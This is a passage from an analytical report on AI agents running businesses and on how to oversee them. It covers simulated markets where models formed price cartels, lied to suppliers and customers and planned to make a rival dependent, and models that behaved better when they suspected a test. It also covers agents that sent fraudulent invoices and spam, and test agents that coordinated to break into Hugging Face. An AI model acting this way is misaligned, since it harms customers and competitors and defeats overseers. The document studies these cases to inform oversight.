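| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six Arena games |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Formed cartels and lied about refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Did not collude; lied to suppliers and rivals, and hid duplicate shipments |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion; lied to suppliers and refused refunds |
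| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Formed cartels and lied about refunds |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices and never accepted a cartel |

Honest models appear at both the top and bottom of the table, so a model evidently doesn't have to lie to do well. Lying clearly increased earnings in single deals, but we can't tell from the table whether it does so over a year, because better negotiators may earn more whether or not they lie. Measuring the effect over a year would require running the same model with and without a ban on false statements.

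### Making a rival dependent

One of Fable 5's ideas was to turn a competitor into its wholesale customer. It wrote of "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain", which would let it dictate the competitor's prices. Andon Labs had already seen earlier Claude models use control of supply this way.

To illustrate such a plan with invented prices, suppose Fable 5 buys cola in bulk at $1.10 a can while its rival pays $1.50. Fable 5 offers to supply the rival at $1.30. The rival saves 20 cents a can and stops writing to wholesalers, and Fable 5 earns 20 cents on each can it supplies. Some months later, after the rival's old supplier has closed, Fable 5 offers the $1.30 price only to customers that resell the cola for at least $2.15 a can, and charges others $1.70. The rival can refuse, but its machine will be empty until it finds another supplier.

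The rival accepts each contract because it is the best offer available that day, but loses its freedom to set prices as a result. Fable 5 would not need to hack anything or make a threat. This is a simple example of institution-mediated agency, since the influence comes from buying, selling and keeping a contract. It also resembles the early part of Christiano's story, in which a system gains influence by being useful.

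Legal action against the contract might also be slower. American courts treat price-fixing between competitors as illegal in itself, but since a 2007 Supreme Court decision they have judged a supplier's minimum resale price by its effects in each case. A supplier that also competes with its customer would attract more suspicion than most, but a prosecutor might still have to show that the contract harmed competition, which takes much longer than producing an email that proposes a cartel.

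The quotation is evidence that Fable 5 planned to make a rival dependent on it, but it doesn't show that the rival became dependent. Human wholesalers also like customers who can't easily leave, and Fable 5 sought control of the supply chain to make money, as its operator had told it to. Nothing in the episode suggests that it sought control for its own sake. But the same contracts would also serve a system with some other long-term aim, and an outsider who saw only the invoices could not tell which aim the system had.

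### What a few words in the instructions can do

The instruction to maximise money may explain some of this. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer tested the effect of instructions in a simpler task in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). They had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices against each other in a market much like the one used for the Q-learning sellers. The agents could not communicate. In each round, each agent saw past prices, its own profits and notes it had written to itself earlier.

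The researchers compared two sets of instructions. Both told the agent to maximise long-run profit. One also told it not to do anything that would undermine profitability, while the other reminded it that charging less than a competitor usually increases sales. Neither mentioned collusion. Prices were above the competitive level in both cases, but they were substantially higher when agents were told not to undermine profitability. The agents often wrote in their notes that they wanted to avoid a price war, and the researchers identified this as one reason for the high prices.

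The language model agents reached collusive prices within 300 rounds, whereas the Q-learning programs typically needed hundreds of thousands. A language model's training data presumably includes a great deal about price wars, so it doesn't have to learn about them from scratch in the market. The objection that learning programs are too slow to collude in a real market is therefore weak for language models.

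The wording also makes it harder to tell an operator's goal from the model's own. A shop owner who writes "don't undermine profitability" is asking for ordinary prudence, and the idea that prudence means not undercutting rivals comes from the model's training. If customers then overpay, the owner can truthfully say that nobody asked the model to keep prices high.

### Would they treat real people this way?

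Instructions can't fully explain the cartels, because GPT-5.5 received the same ones as Fable 5 and never joined one. This suggests that differences in training also matter. Results from real shops suggest the same. In 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 3.7 nearly the same instruction to generate profits from a shop in its office, but employees talked the model into discounts and giveaways.

Opus 4.8 allows a closer comparison, since it was probably running Andon Market when Luna recommended the dismissal. In the shop it approved every request for time off. In the simulation it overpaid suppliers and fell for scams, which looks similarly accommodating, but it also raised drink prices by about 34 per cent as part of a cartel. Perhaps it agrees to whatever others ask, and in the Arena a rival sometimes asked it to fix prices. That would explain why it accepted Fable 5's invitations, but not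 why it threatened another seller with a price war.

The presence of real people could also affect how models behave. Luna dealt by phone with staff who knew what they wanted, while the simulated customers were only messages. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip paying one because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". If models behave badly only when they believe that nobody real will suffer, the Arena is weak evidence about real markets. According to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, Andon Labs' co-founder answers that a model differs from a person playing a video game, because it is less clear that models reliably tell a simulation from reality.

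A model that suspects it is being tested can also become more cautious. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 knew in November that it was taking the vending test and remembered the paper about it. It thought a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and customers' complaints were exam questions. It placed only small orders and paid about 40 per cent more for the same goods. It finished twelfth with $9,628, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first with $16,484. Andon Labs attributes only part of the poor result to this caution.

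Models can also behave better because they know they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that adding one line, which said that the environment measured agents' behaviour, cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34 to 7 per cent. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. The post describes these results, which came from a few days' work, as very tentative. If they hold up, good behaviour in an obvious simulation is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, at least for the newest Claude models.

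No one has established how often this happens, either. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts. The company gave little or no estimate of whether the awareness made those choices better or worse.

The Arena also had no one who could punish a cartel. Real sellers risk fines and, in the United States, prison, and real customers can dispute a charge with their bank. Opus 4.8's concern about consequences suggests that it would have behaved differently if the management had acted on complaints. Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to induce it, but it lied and colluded. Andon Labs speculates that what Fable 5 was willing to do depended on how easy each act was to detect, not how much harm it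 did. If so, stricter management might have led it to form fewer written cartels and silently match prices more often.

Models have also misbehaved when running businesses with real money. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes giving seven models $300 each, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. Within 72 hours, Qwen 3.8 had sent so many emails that its email providers blocked it. It kept trying to get money from strangers by switching to the payment company Stripe, through which it sent them invoices totaling $12,431 for work it had never done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and spammed them. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices, and none of the seven businesses had any revenue.

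A later experiment, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, had stricter rules, which banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). Three models each started five real businesses, with names such as Same Day Funeral Programs and Santa Picked Up. All 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Winning real customers is evidently much harder, even for models that can multiply $500 many times over in a simulation, so a plan like Fable 5's might also fail against a real competitor with other suppliers and a lawyer.

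The difference between the Arena and the shop could therefore still be due to the model's training, its belief that nothing was real, the absence of punishment, or the absence of people asking for kindness. Andon Labs runs both, so it could test these explanations separately. It could put Opus 5, which took part in a cartel in every Arena game, in charge of Andon Market under Luna's instructions. It could also replace one of the Arena's rival models with a human player and tell the other models, or give the simulated management the power to impose fines.

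## Whether an AI system can hold money and a company

The models in the Arena had only simulated balances, and Luna spends money that belongs to Andon Labs. An AI system that could hold real money and control its own company might keep buying and hiring after its makers lost interest or changed their minds. The best-known step toward this is Truth Terminal, a language-model persona that received $50,000 in bitcoin in 2024 and then helped drive up the price of a cryptocurrency.

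### Truth Terminal and the GOAT token

Andy Ayrey, whom Helm describes as an artist and web designer living in rural New Zealand, created Truth Terminal. He gave the model an account on X, where it posted crude jokes and a mock religion based on an old internet shock image. In July 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen began chatting with it, and it negotiated a grant from him. In a public statement quoted by DL News, Andreessen called the money an unconditional research grant to the bot and its creator.

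The model also pitched him a token, a digital coin that people can trade. According to The Defiant's *Sentient AI agent funded by Marc Andreessen adopts its own memecoin*, only people who had interacted enough with the model's posts would be able to buy the token. Users began replying to the posts, hoping to qualify, but the model never launched it.

Somebody else launched one on 10 October. Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* reports that the token, GOAT, was named after the mock religion and created on a website that makes such tokens. Index.vn's *AI bot that posts unusual content receives $50,000 in bitcoin*, a second-hand account, adds that the anonymous creator sent some of the tokens to Truth Terminal's wallet. A user then encouraged the model to discuss GOAT, the model posted an endorsement, and traders bought it. GOAT's total value soon reached $450 million.

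Ayrey denied launching GOAT. He confirmed that he controlled the X account and watched it in case the model posted something racist, but said he had deleted only two posts. The endorsements therefore stayed up because he allowed them to. He also managed the wallet, and according to IQ.wiki he promised to transfer it to a legal entity such as a trust. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* reports that he admitted the model was only semi-autonomous and often relied on human discretion.

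Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), in *Truth Terminal*, give the model more credit. They say the grant sparked its ambition to launch a token, which eventually led to GOAT. The model had raised the idea months earlier, and its posts supplied both the theme and the audience. But a stranger chose when to create GOAT and gave the model a stake in it, and another brought up the subject. When the wallet's contents were worth about $832,000, all the GOAT in existence was worth over $400 million, so the wallet held at most about 0.2 per cent of it. On this evidence, speculators used the model more than it steered them. Traders reacted to its posts much as other programs had reacted to Navinder Sarao's orders, but Sarao had planned for the reaction. A good test would have been to send the model several other tokens and see whether it praised them all.

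GOAT's total value passed $1 billion in November 2024 and had fallen by more than 90 per cent by the following April. The wallet kept growing for a while as other AI-themed tokens appeared, and Index.vn puts its peak at around $40 million. That is a value on paper, and selling so many of these tokens at once would have brought in far less.

### A company with no members

Spending bitcoin requires only a secret key, which a program can store as easily as a person can. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, pointed out that software could therefore do business for itself without a bank. But only a legal person can rent a warehouse or sue a supplier. Bayern, a law professor, argued that software could do these things through a limited liability company (LLC). An LLC's owners are called members, and they set its internal rules in an operating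 agreement.

His method has four steps:

1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a certain program decides, and continues to exist if it has no members.
3. She transfers money to the company, along with the program and the computers it runs on.
4. She resigns.

The company can still own property, sign contracts and go to court, and its agreement requires it to follow the program. The law treats the program as a thing throughout. *In the Company of Robots* (Bayern, 2021) notes that the method works however intelligent the software is. Even a rule that always lent the company's money to the highest bidder would be enough.

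One objection is that LLC statutes expect a company to have members. *Forming and operating a Wyoming DAO LLC* (Dilendorf, 2021) explains that Wyoming's statute gives the last member, or that person's representative, 90 days to name a new one. Bayern (2019) replies that such a rule is easy to satisfy without giving anyone power, since an LLC could have thousands of members who may act only if they all agree. One permissive state would also be enough, because American courts generally govern a company's internal affairs by the law of the state where it was formed. This reply works well against a rule that only requires a company to have members, but it would fail against a statute that required a member with the power to stop the software.

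Courts might also refuse to recognise such a company. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), Bayern lists reasons that critics expect judges to give: the result is too far outside legal experience, robots might take over the world, and law exists to promote human rights. He rejects all of them as predictions of what courts would do. No American court appears to have ruled on a memberless company run by software, so his view is untested. In Cambridge University Press's *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021), he says such companies "already work today" and would be very hard to prevent.

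Banks are probably a bigger obstacle than judges. American rules require a bank to form a reasonable belief that it knows who its customer is. Before lending to an LLC, a bank usually contacts the people who run it, and a memberless company has no such people. Other checks are weaker. Delaware and Wyoming will form an LLC without learning who owns it, and since March 2025 the US Treasury has exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners. So a program with bitcoin and no bank account could have a company, but it would struggle to pay rent or wages. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki wants to ban businesses run by algorithms because he thinks they would be useful mainly for crime.

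### The algorithmic corporation

Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *How to Count AIs*. They think companies run by AI but owned by people could make AI systems easier to hold to account.

One article begins with a householder who lets an AI assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, queries another developer's model and sends out cheap models to examine nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. The cheap models no longer exist, and every surviving system reports that it stayed within its instructions.

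A court would need to know which person stood behind the agents, a problem the article calls thin identity. It would also need to know which of the programs share a goal, so that a penalty falls on the right ones. This is the problem of thick identity. Suppose the police punish Anna whenever she or her identical twin, Betty, misbehaves. Betty has no reason to behave if she doesn't care about Anna. If each twin is content as long as either of them prospers, punishing one achieves little, and the police should treat the pair as a single offender. An investigator can rarely tell which case applies to programs that copy themselves and vanish within minutes.

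The proposed algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, avoids the need to count programs. Its human owner, whose name is on record, gives a master key to an AI manager. The manager can issue limited digital passes to other programs, such as one that lets a copy spend up to $100 or one that lets it read network settings but not change them. A bank or supplier checks the pass before dealing with the program. Whatever a program does with a valid pass counts as the corporation's act, and the passes can be traced back to the master key.

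Control of money is supposed to give this changing group of programs stable goals. Any AI system needs computing power to run, and the corporation's account pays for it. A manager that gave a broad pass to a program with different aims could lose everything and have no legal way to recover it. The manager therefore has reason to trust only programs that share its goals and to give the others narrow passes. Some managers will judge badly, but their corporations will run out of money and stop, so the corporations that survive should be those that act consistently.

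The evidence for this so far is mixed. Claude Opus 4.8 seemed to turn down a cartel in the Arena because of the possible consequences, which suggests that penalties can influence a model. But Luna kept approving leave while its shop's money ran down. Behaviour can also be consistent without being good. A corporation that defrauded customers without getting caught would survive too, and might grow faster than an honest rival.

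### What a victim could recover

A victim would sue the A-corp itself, and a court could take its assets. The A-corp could not argue that one of its programs had exceeded its authority, as an ordinary company sometimes can with an employee. Its owner would normally lose only what the corporation was worth. A court could make the owner pay more for giving the corporation too little money, mixing its funds with their own, using it for fraud or ordering the wrongdoing. Forrest, a lawyer quoted in Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, says the outcome would also depend on whether the AI acted within its owner's expectations.

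Limiting owners' losses is meant to attract them to the scheme, but it may also make them careless. In a paper summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank points out that AI companies would cost almost nothing to create, so an owner could split one business among many of them.

Suppose an owner's AI agents have a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $1 million of damage, and $5,000 of testing would remove the risk. If one company with $1 million runs all the agents, skipping the tests costs the owner an expected $10,000 a year, so the owner pays for them. Suppose instead that the owner spreads the agents over 100 companies with $10,000 each. Only the company that does the damage has to pay, and it can lose no more than its $10,000. The expected cost of skipping the tests falls to $100, well below the price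 of testing, and the victim is left with $990,000 of uncompensated damage.

*How to Count AIs* answers that registration fees and minimum capital would discourage owners from splitting a business among many companies, and that courts should be quick to make owners who do so pay. Zucca finds that capital requirements for each company lose their force when owners can split a business cheaply. Making all of one owner's companies liable for each other's debts would restore the incentive in the example, but it would also remove much of the protection meant to attract owners. It would not address Zucca's other concern, that many owners' companies would run on the same model. One defect could then cause harm through all of them at once, while the model's developer bore only a small fraction of the cost.

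A separate company for an AI system could also give businesses a new excuse for the system's mistakes. In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told a customer that he could claim a discount after booking. *Principals* (D'Souza, 2026) reports that the airline in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It also reports that a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay. If the chatbot had belonged to an A-corp, the argument would have had some basis. The airline might still have lost, because a business that authorises an A-corp to negotiate for it would generally be bound by the result.

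### A lasting means of acting

An A-corp would persist while the programs inside it came and went. This makes it possible to sue, but it also worries critics, because a system like the influence-seekers Christiano described could use an A-corp to build up wealth while it behaved well. *How to Count AIs* replies that money in a registered company is visible and a court can seize it, whereas an AI system without that option might gather resources in secret. A system with a lawful way to pursue its goals would also have less reason to rebel, and other A-corps that profited from trade would have reason to help stop it if it did.

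These replies assume that courts stay stronger than the companies they judge, which the gradual disempowerment argument gives reasons to doubt. The law also does not ordinarily let AI systems keep money for themselves, and the A-corp proposal could weaken that safeguard. Beren Millidge's prediction that human owners will lose control of capital requires AI systems to keep some money. In an A-corp, a manager could pay other programs by letting them spend some of its resources on their own purposes, and the human owner might reward a successful manager the same way.

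The owner could still take out the money and close the corporation, which nobody could do with Bayern's memberless company. But an owner who was earning well from it would be reluctant to do so, like the boards in Critch's production web. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) warn that companies run only by machines could gradually disempower people. They would require human control of AI systems and records of the systems' decisions that people can read in court. The A-corp's strongest feature, that its actions can be traced to a named owner, is compatible with both requirements. The case for letting its AI manager act without continuous human oversight is much weaker, because it relies on market pressures that nobody has yet tested on such companies.

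### State bans and Delaware's draft

AI systems are not legal persons under American law. In March 2025 a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a machine cannot be the author of a copyrighted work, partly because the Copyright Act gives ownership to the author and a machine cannot own property.

Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have banned legal personhood for AI, and legislators have introduced similar bills in 12 states since 2022, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). A proposed Kentucky law would deny AI legal personhood and stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

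The enacted bans do not settle whether an AI system that is not a legal person may run a company, which is one. Tennessee has both a ban and a law recognising organisations governed by a "consensus algorithm". Newer bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin would bar AI systems from owning property or holding corporate office. Even these bills might not cover Bayern's arrangement, in which the company owns the property and the program holds no office.

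Delaware, where more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are registered, is considering allowing AI agents to manage companies. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated 2 June, would create the "artificial intelligence company" for a 30-month trial. A committee that includes the state's attorney general and chief justice would choose the participants and could exempt them from some state laws. Each participant would have to prove that its AI company has enough capital and swear that it can terminate the agent.

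Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, explain that the company would have a single owner, who would be liable for its debts only if they underfunded it or used it for fraud or a wilful violation of law. The company would have to keep a log and tell customers that it was part of a trial, and it could not go into banking. They argue that a ban would only drive such businesses offshore. Both have a stake in the plan, because Nay's company leads the partnership developing it and Patibanda-Sanchez, as Delaware's secretary of state, would chair the committee.

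The draft is weaker than the A-corp proposal on one important point. Only an organisation formed in Delaware could take part, so the AI company's immediate owner would be another company rather than a person. The application must name a human contact, but that person need not be the one who profits.

On 26 October the chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, James Comer, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan (TechSpot, *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*, 2026). *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports that nobody had introduced the bill as of 19 November, and that it would exempt many of the records companies submit from the state's freedom of information law. If that exemption becomes law, the public may be unable to check the agents' behavior before legislators decide whether to make such companies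 permanent.

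## Overseeing goals that are pursued through many organisations

Delaware's committee would approve AI companies one at a time. Most oversight works this way, with an inspector checking whether a single product, firm or decision follows the rules. An inspector who checked the glove market this way would have found nothing wrong.

### When every system passes its own test

Suppose an auditor visits the forty hospitals after the shortage. At each one, she confirms that the assistant scored the bids as instructed, then asks what would have happened if that hospital had never installed it. Assume the glove maker could have kept its warehouse if ten hospitals had kept buying from it. If one hospital had kept its old clerks, the other thirty-nine would still have bought the cheapest gloves, and the warehouse would still have closed. The auditor would therefore conclude at every hospital that the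 assistant made no difference, even though the forty assistants together left the region without gloves.

She could find the cause only by studying the hospitals as a group, for instance by comparing the region with one where hospitals had no assistants. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "agentic alignment drift" for cases in which AI agents that behave well when tested alone interact to produce a harmful result, such as collusion. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) adds that a system can do exactly what its organisation wants and still cause harm, because the organisation's goals may conflict with other people's.

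Some joint failures also involve disobedience. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, gives figures for the July 2026 incident at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents were taking cybersecurity tests that were supposed to keep them apart. They found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided up the work. About 700 of them helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out about the tests. Testing a single agent alone could have missed this, because it would have had no other agents to coordinate with.

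### Who can see, attribute and stop

An overseer of many systems has to see what they are doing together, including effects outside the software, such as a warehouse closing. It then has to trace the result to an instruction, a model or a person, and it needs the power to stop the process in time. Usually, no single body can do all three.

| Setting | Sees the whole | Attributes the result | Can stop it |
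|---|---|---|---|
| Share and futures trading | Exchanges and regulators | Regulators, after months | Exchanges, within seconds |
| Rent-setting software | The software company | Courts, after years | Courts and legislators |
| Ride-hailing | The platform | Regulators and courts, after years | The platform, or a regulator by order |
| Welfare debts | The department | Public inquiries, after years | Ministers and courts |
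| Agents inside an AI developer | The developer | The developer and evaluators it invites | The developer |
| The glove market | Nobody | Nobody | The hospitals, if they act together |

Trading has the best oversight of these settings because exchanges must keep detailed records and can halt the market themselves. In most of the others, the party that sees the most also benefits when the process continues. In the glove market, the vendor knows how the assistants rank suppliers, and the glove makers know which warehouses have closed. The health ministry could order hospitals to hold spare stock, but it hears from neither the vendor nor the glove makers.

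### What human reviewers catch

Governments often try to solve the problem by requiring a person to check the software's decisions. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restricted decisions made solely by computer, some directed officials to use their discretion, and others required "meaningful" human involvement. Green concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies can do harm, because an agency can defend a faulty tool by saying that someone will catch its mistakes, and then blame that person for missing them.

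Experiments since then support his doubts about reviewers. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced were correct 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong.

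People may not defer to computers any more than to other advisers. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants followed an algorithm's advice about as often as the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group. Civil servants who took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal did not show this pattern, and the researchers suspect the scandal had made them more careful.

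Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the person was better at the task than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. So a reviewer is most useful where they know something the software doesn't, as the hospital's old clerks did when they remembered who had helped out in a bad winter.

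Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review. These requirements would have been a serious obstacle for Robodebt, because its own trials had shown that most people did not make contact. They would have helped the hospitals less, because a purchasing officer could check every score on the list and still not learn that a warehouse had closed.

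### Europe's postponed duty

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Companies that make these systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, reject their output and stop them. The design must also help those people stay aware that they may rely on the system too readily. The Act also requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

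This duty does not apply yet. It was due to cover the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the law in July. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the obligations for those uses now start on 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety rules, the start date is August 2028. The delay also covers other duties. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, which describes the original proposal, lists risk management, data, record-keeping and accuracy alongside Article 14.

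Even in 2027, the duty will not cover many of the cases described so far. Annex III includes decisions about public benefits and software that assigns work or evaluates workers, so it would probably have covered the Dutch risk model. Robodebt might not have been covered, because the Act is not meant for programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people. Annex III does not list share trading, rents or a hospital's choice of gloves. Article 14 concerns the oversight of each system, so it does not make anyone responsible for examining forty of them together.

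### Counting the decisions people still make

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring human influence directly. For the economy, they would track AI's share of GDP as a category separate from labour and capital, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they would measure how much of the widely read or watched material is still made by people. For the state, they would track how complex new laws have become, how much AI contributes to drafting and applying them, and whether elections still change policy. They also want to detect early when influence spreads from one area to another, for example when companies use AI to lobby.

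These figures could have revealed a trend that no single audit would show. If a health ministry had known that software was choosing the suppliers for most of a region's orders, it would have had a reason to ask what the software left out.

It is hard to tell whether a person or an AI made a decision. Suppose the forty hospitals place 20,000 orders a year, and officers choose the supplier at the top of the AI's list for 19,600 of them. The AI made none of the 20,000 decisions if the person who signs counts as the decision-maker, but 98 per cent of them if following the list counts as letting the AI decide. Neither figure is right, because officers may often have agreed with the list for good reasons.

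A hospital could test how far the software's ranking of suppliers determines what its officers approve. On 400 randomly chosen orders, the software could rank a clearly worse supplier first, and a second person could correct the purchase before it went out. If officers approved the worse supplier on 380 of those orders, the ranking would be determining nearly all their choices.

Companies are unlikely to publish such results voluntarily, so national statistical offices would need legal power to collect them. Governments would also have to avoid setting targets too soon, because a firm that had to keep AI's share of decisions below half could meet the target by hiring people to sign off on decisions made by AI.

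### Names and records for AI agents

A different approach is to make every AI agent identifiable. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each agent an unforgeable cryptographic identity linked to a verified legal owner. The link would extend to any agents that the first one created. A ledger would record each agent's transactions and decisions, and no one could change past entries. The algorithmic corporation would similarly trace digital passes to a company.

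Törnberg argues that responsibility has to rest with an identifiable person or organisation, because an operator can copy, replace or reconfigure an agent. A bad reputation has little effect on an agent whose owner can start a fresh copy under a new name. He also proposes recording which model an agent runs on. Such a record would have settled the confusion over which version of Claude was managing Andon Market.

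Records of this kind would have helped in cases where the problem was in particular messages or payments. They would have connected Qwen 3.8's invoices to whoever was running it, and shown which seller in a cartel first proposed a price floor. They would have been much less useful in the glove market, where every order had a named buyer, a named seller and a valid signature, and an investigator with the full ledger would still have needed to know about the warehouse.

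The scheme also depends on others refusing to deal with unregistered agents. Banks, shops and websites would have to check each customer's identity and turn away those without one, even if a competitor would serve them. Governments would have to recognise one another's registers, or an owner could register wherever the checks were weakest.

### Distributional AGI safety

The proposal by Tomašev and his co-authors at Google DeepMind covers much more than identity. It starts from the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will first appear as a "patchwork" of many limited agents that hand work to one another. To write a financial report, for example, one agent might ask a second to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse them. The group could do what no member could do alone, and there might be no clear moment at which it became an AGI.

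The patchwork could include people. Tomašev and colleagues write that a group of agents might hire human experts as contractors for narrow or physical tasks while setting all the objectives itself. This would be the purest form of institution-mediated agency.

They propose four layers of protection:

- **Market design.** Agents trade in a controlled environment whose connections to the outside world are limited and monitored. Circuit breakers slow or halt trading, and agents put down a deposit before taking on risky work.
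- **Safety of each agent.** An agent has to meet minimum standards before it can enter, including that authorised people can interrupt it and any tasks it has passed on.
- **Monitoring.** Software and trained people watch the whole network for signs of collusion, or for a group that is suddenly gaining resources and abilities.
- **Regulation.** Courts assign liability to groups of agents as they do to firms, insurers charge more for riskier agents, and governments limit how much computing power one group can control.

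Market operators would also charge agents for harm they do to others. For example, near-duplicate entries in a shared database would make everyone's searches slower and less accurate, so the fee for adding an entry would rise with its similarity to existing entries. In the glove market, a charge on suppliers without spare stock might have saved the warehouse, but someone would first have had to notice that spare stock mattered and put a price on it.

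The monitoring layer has the best chance of catching a coordinated group such as the one at OpenAI, because it tracks who is communicating with whom. But the proposal is mostly a list of things to build, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many do not fully exist. They also see a central conflict in the proposal, because an agent market is valuable for its effects on the real world, but every connection to the real world is a way for harm to get out. They would have people approve important actions, but expect this to fail if agents act too often for anyone to check or if they learn to manipulate the people checking.

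Developers, market operators, insurers and several governments would all have to take part. A company, a government or the agents themselves would then have a reason to take control of the central register and the power to halt trading.

### A rulebook with fines

Pierucci and colleagues offer a more specific design. They doubt that training or written instructions will reliably restrain a capable agent under pressure, so they would change what it gains and loses by its actions. Their main tool is a "governance graph", a public set of rules on who may act, what an overseer can observe, and which penalty follows which behaviour. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) test the idea in a companion paper, *Institutional AI*. They put language models in charge of firms in a simulated Cournot market, a textbook model in which firms choose how much to produce and total output sets the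 price.

The market comes from earlier work by Lin and colleagues. Two firms sell two products. One firm can make the first product for $40 a unit and the second for $50, and the other firm's costs are reversed. If the firms together produce Q units of a product, its price is 100 − Q/2 dollars. When each firm chooses its most profitable output given what the other produces, it makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other. Both products then sell for about $63, and each firm earns roughly $1,444 a round. If the firms instead divide the market, so that each sells only its cheaper product, each can sell 60 units at $70 and earn $1,800 a round, which is $356 more.

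A penalty deters collusion if pS ≥ Δπ, where p is the chance that the firm pays the penalty, S is its size and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. The lowest fine in the experiment was 35 per cent of a round's profit, or $630 for a firm earning $1,800. It would deter a calculating firm only if the chance of paying it were at least 56 per cent. The highest fine was the whole of a round's profit, so a chance of about 20 per cent would be enough.

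Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three arrangements. The first had no rules against collusion. The second included a written ban in each firm's instructions. In the third, a program monitored sales for signs of collusion and gave offenders a warning, then fines, then a temporary suspension, with ways to regain good standing. Firms received a notice of their status every round. The researchers ran each arrangement 90 times, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with each model paired with itself and with the others.

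| | No rules | Written ban | Monitoring and fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average combined profit per run | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The written ban made little difference on average, and two GPT-5 Mini firms colluded more with it than without it. Fines reduced collusion in all six pairings. This fits the results of Andon Labs' Arena, where models that recognised price-fixing as illegal did it anyway while the simulated management ignored every complaint.

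The program issued 427 fines, nearly five per run, and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs. Many firms evidently broke the rules, paid fines and then changed course, so the threat of punishment was not the only reason they came to comply.

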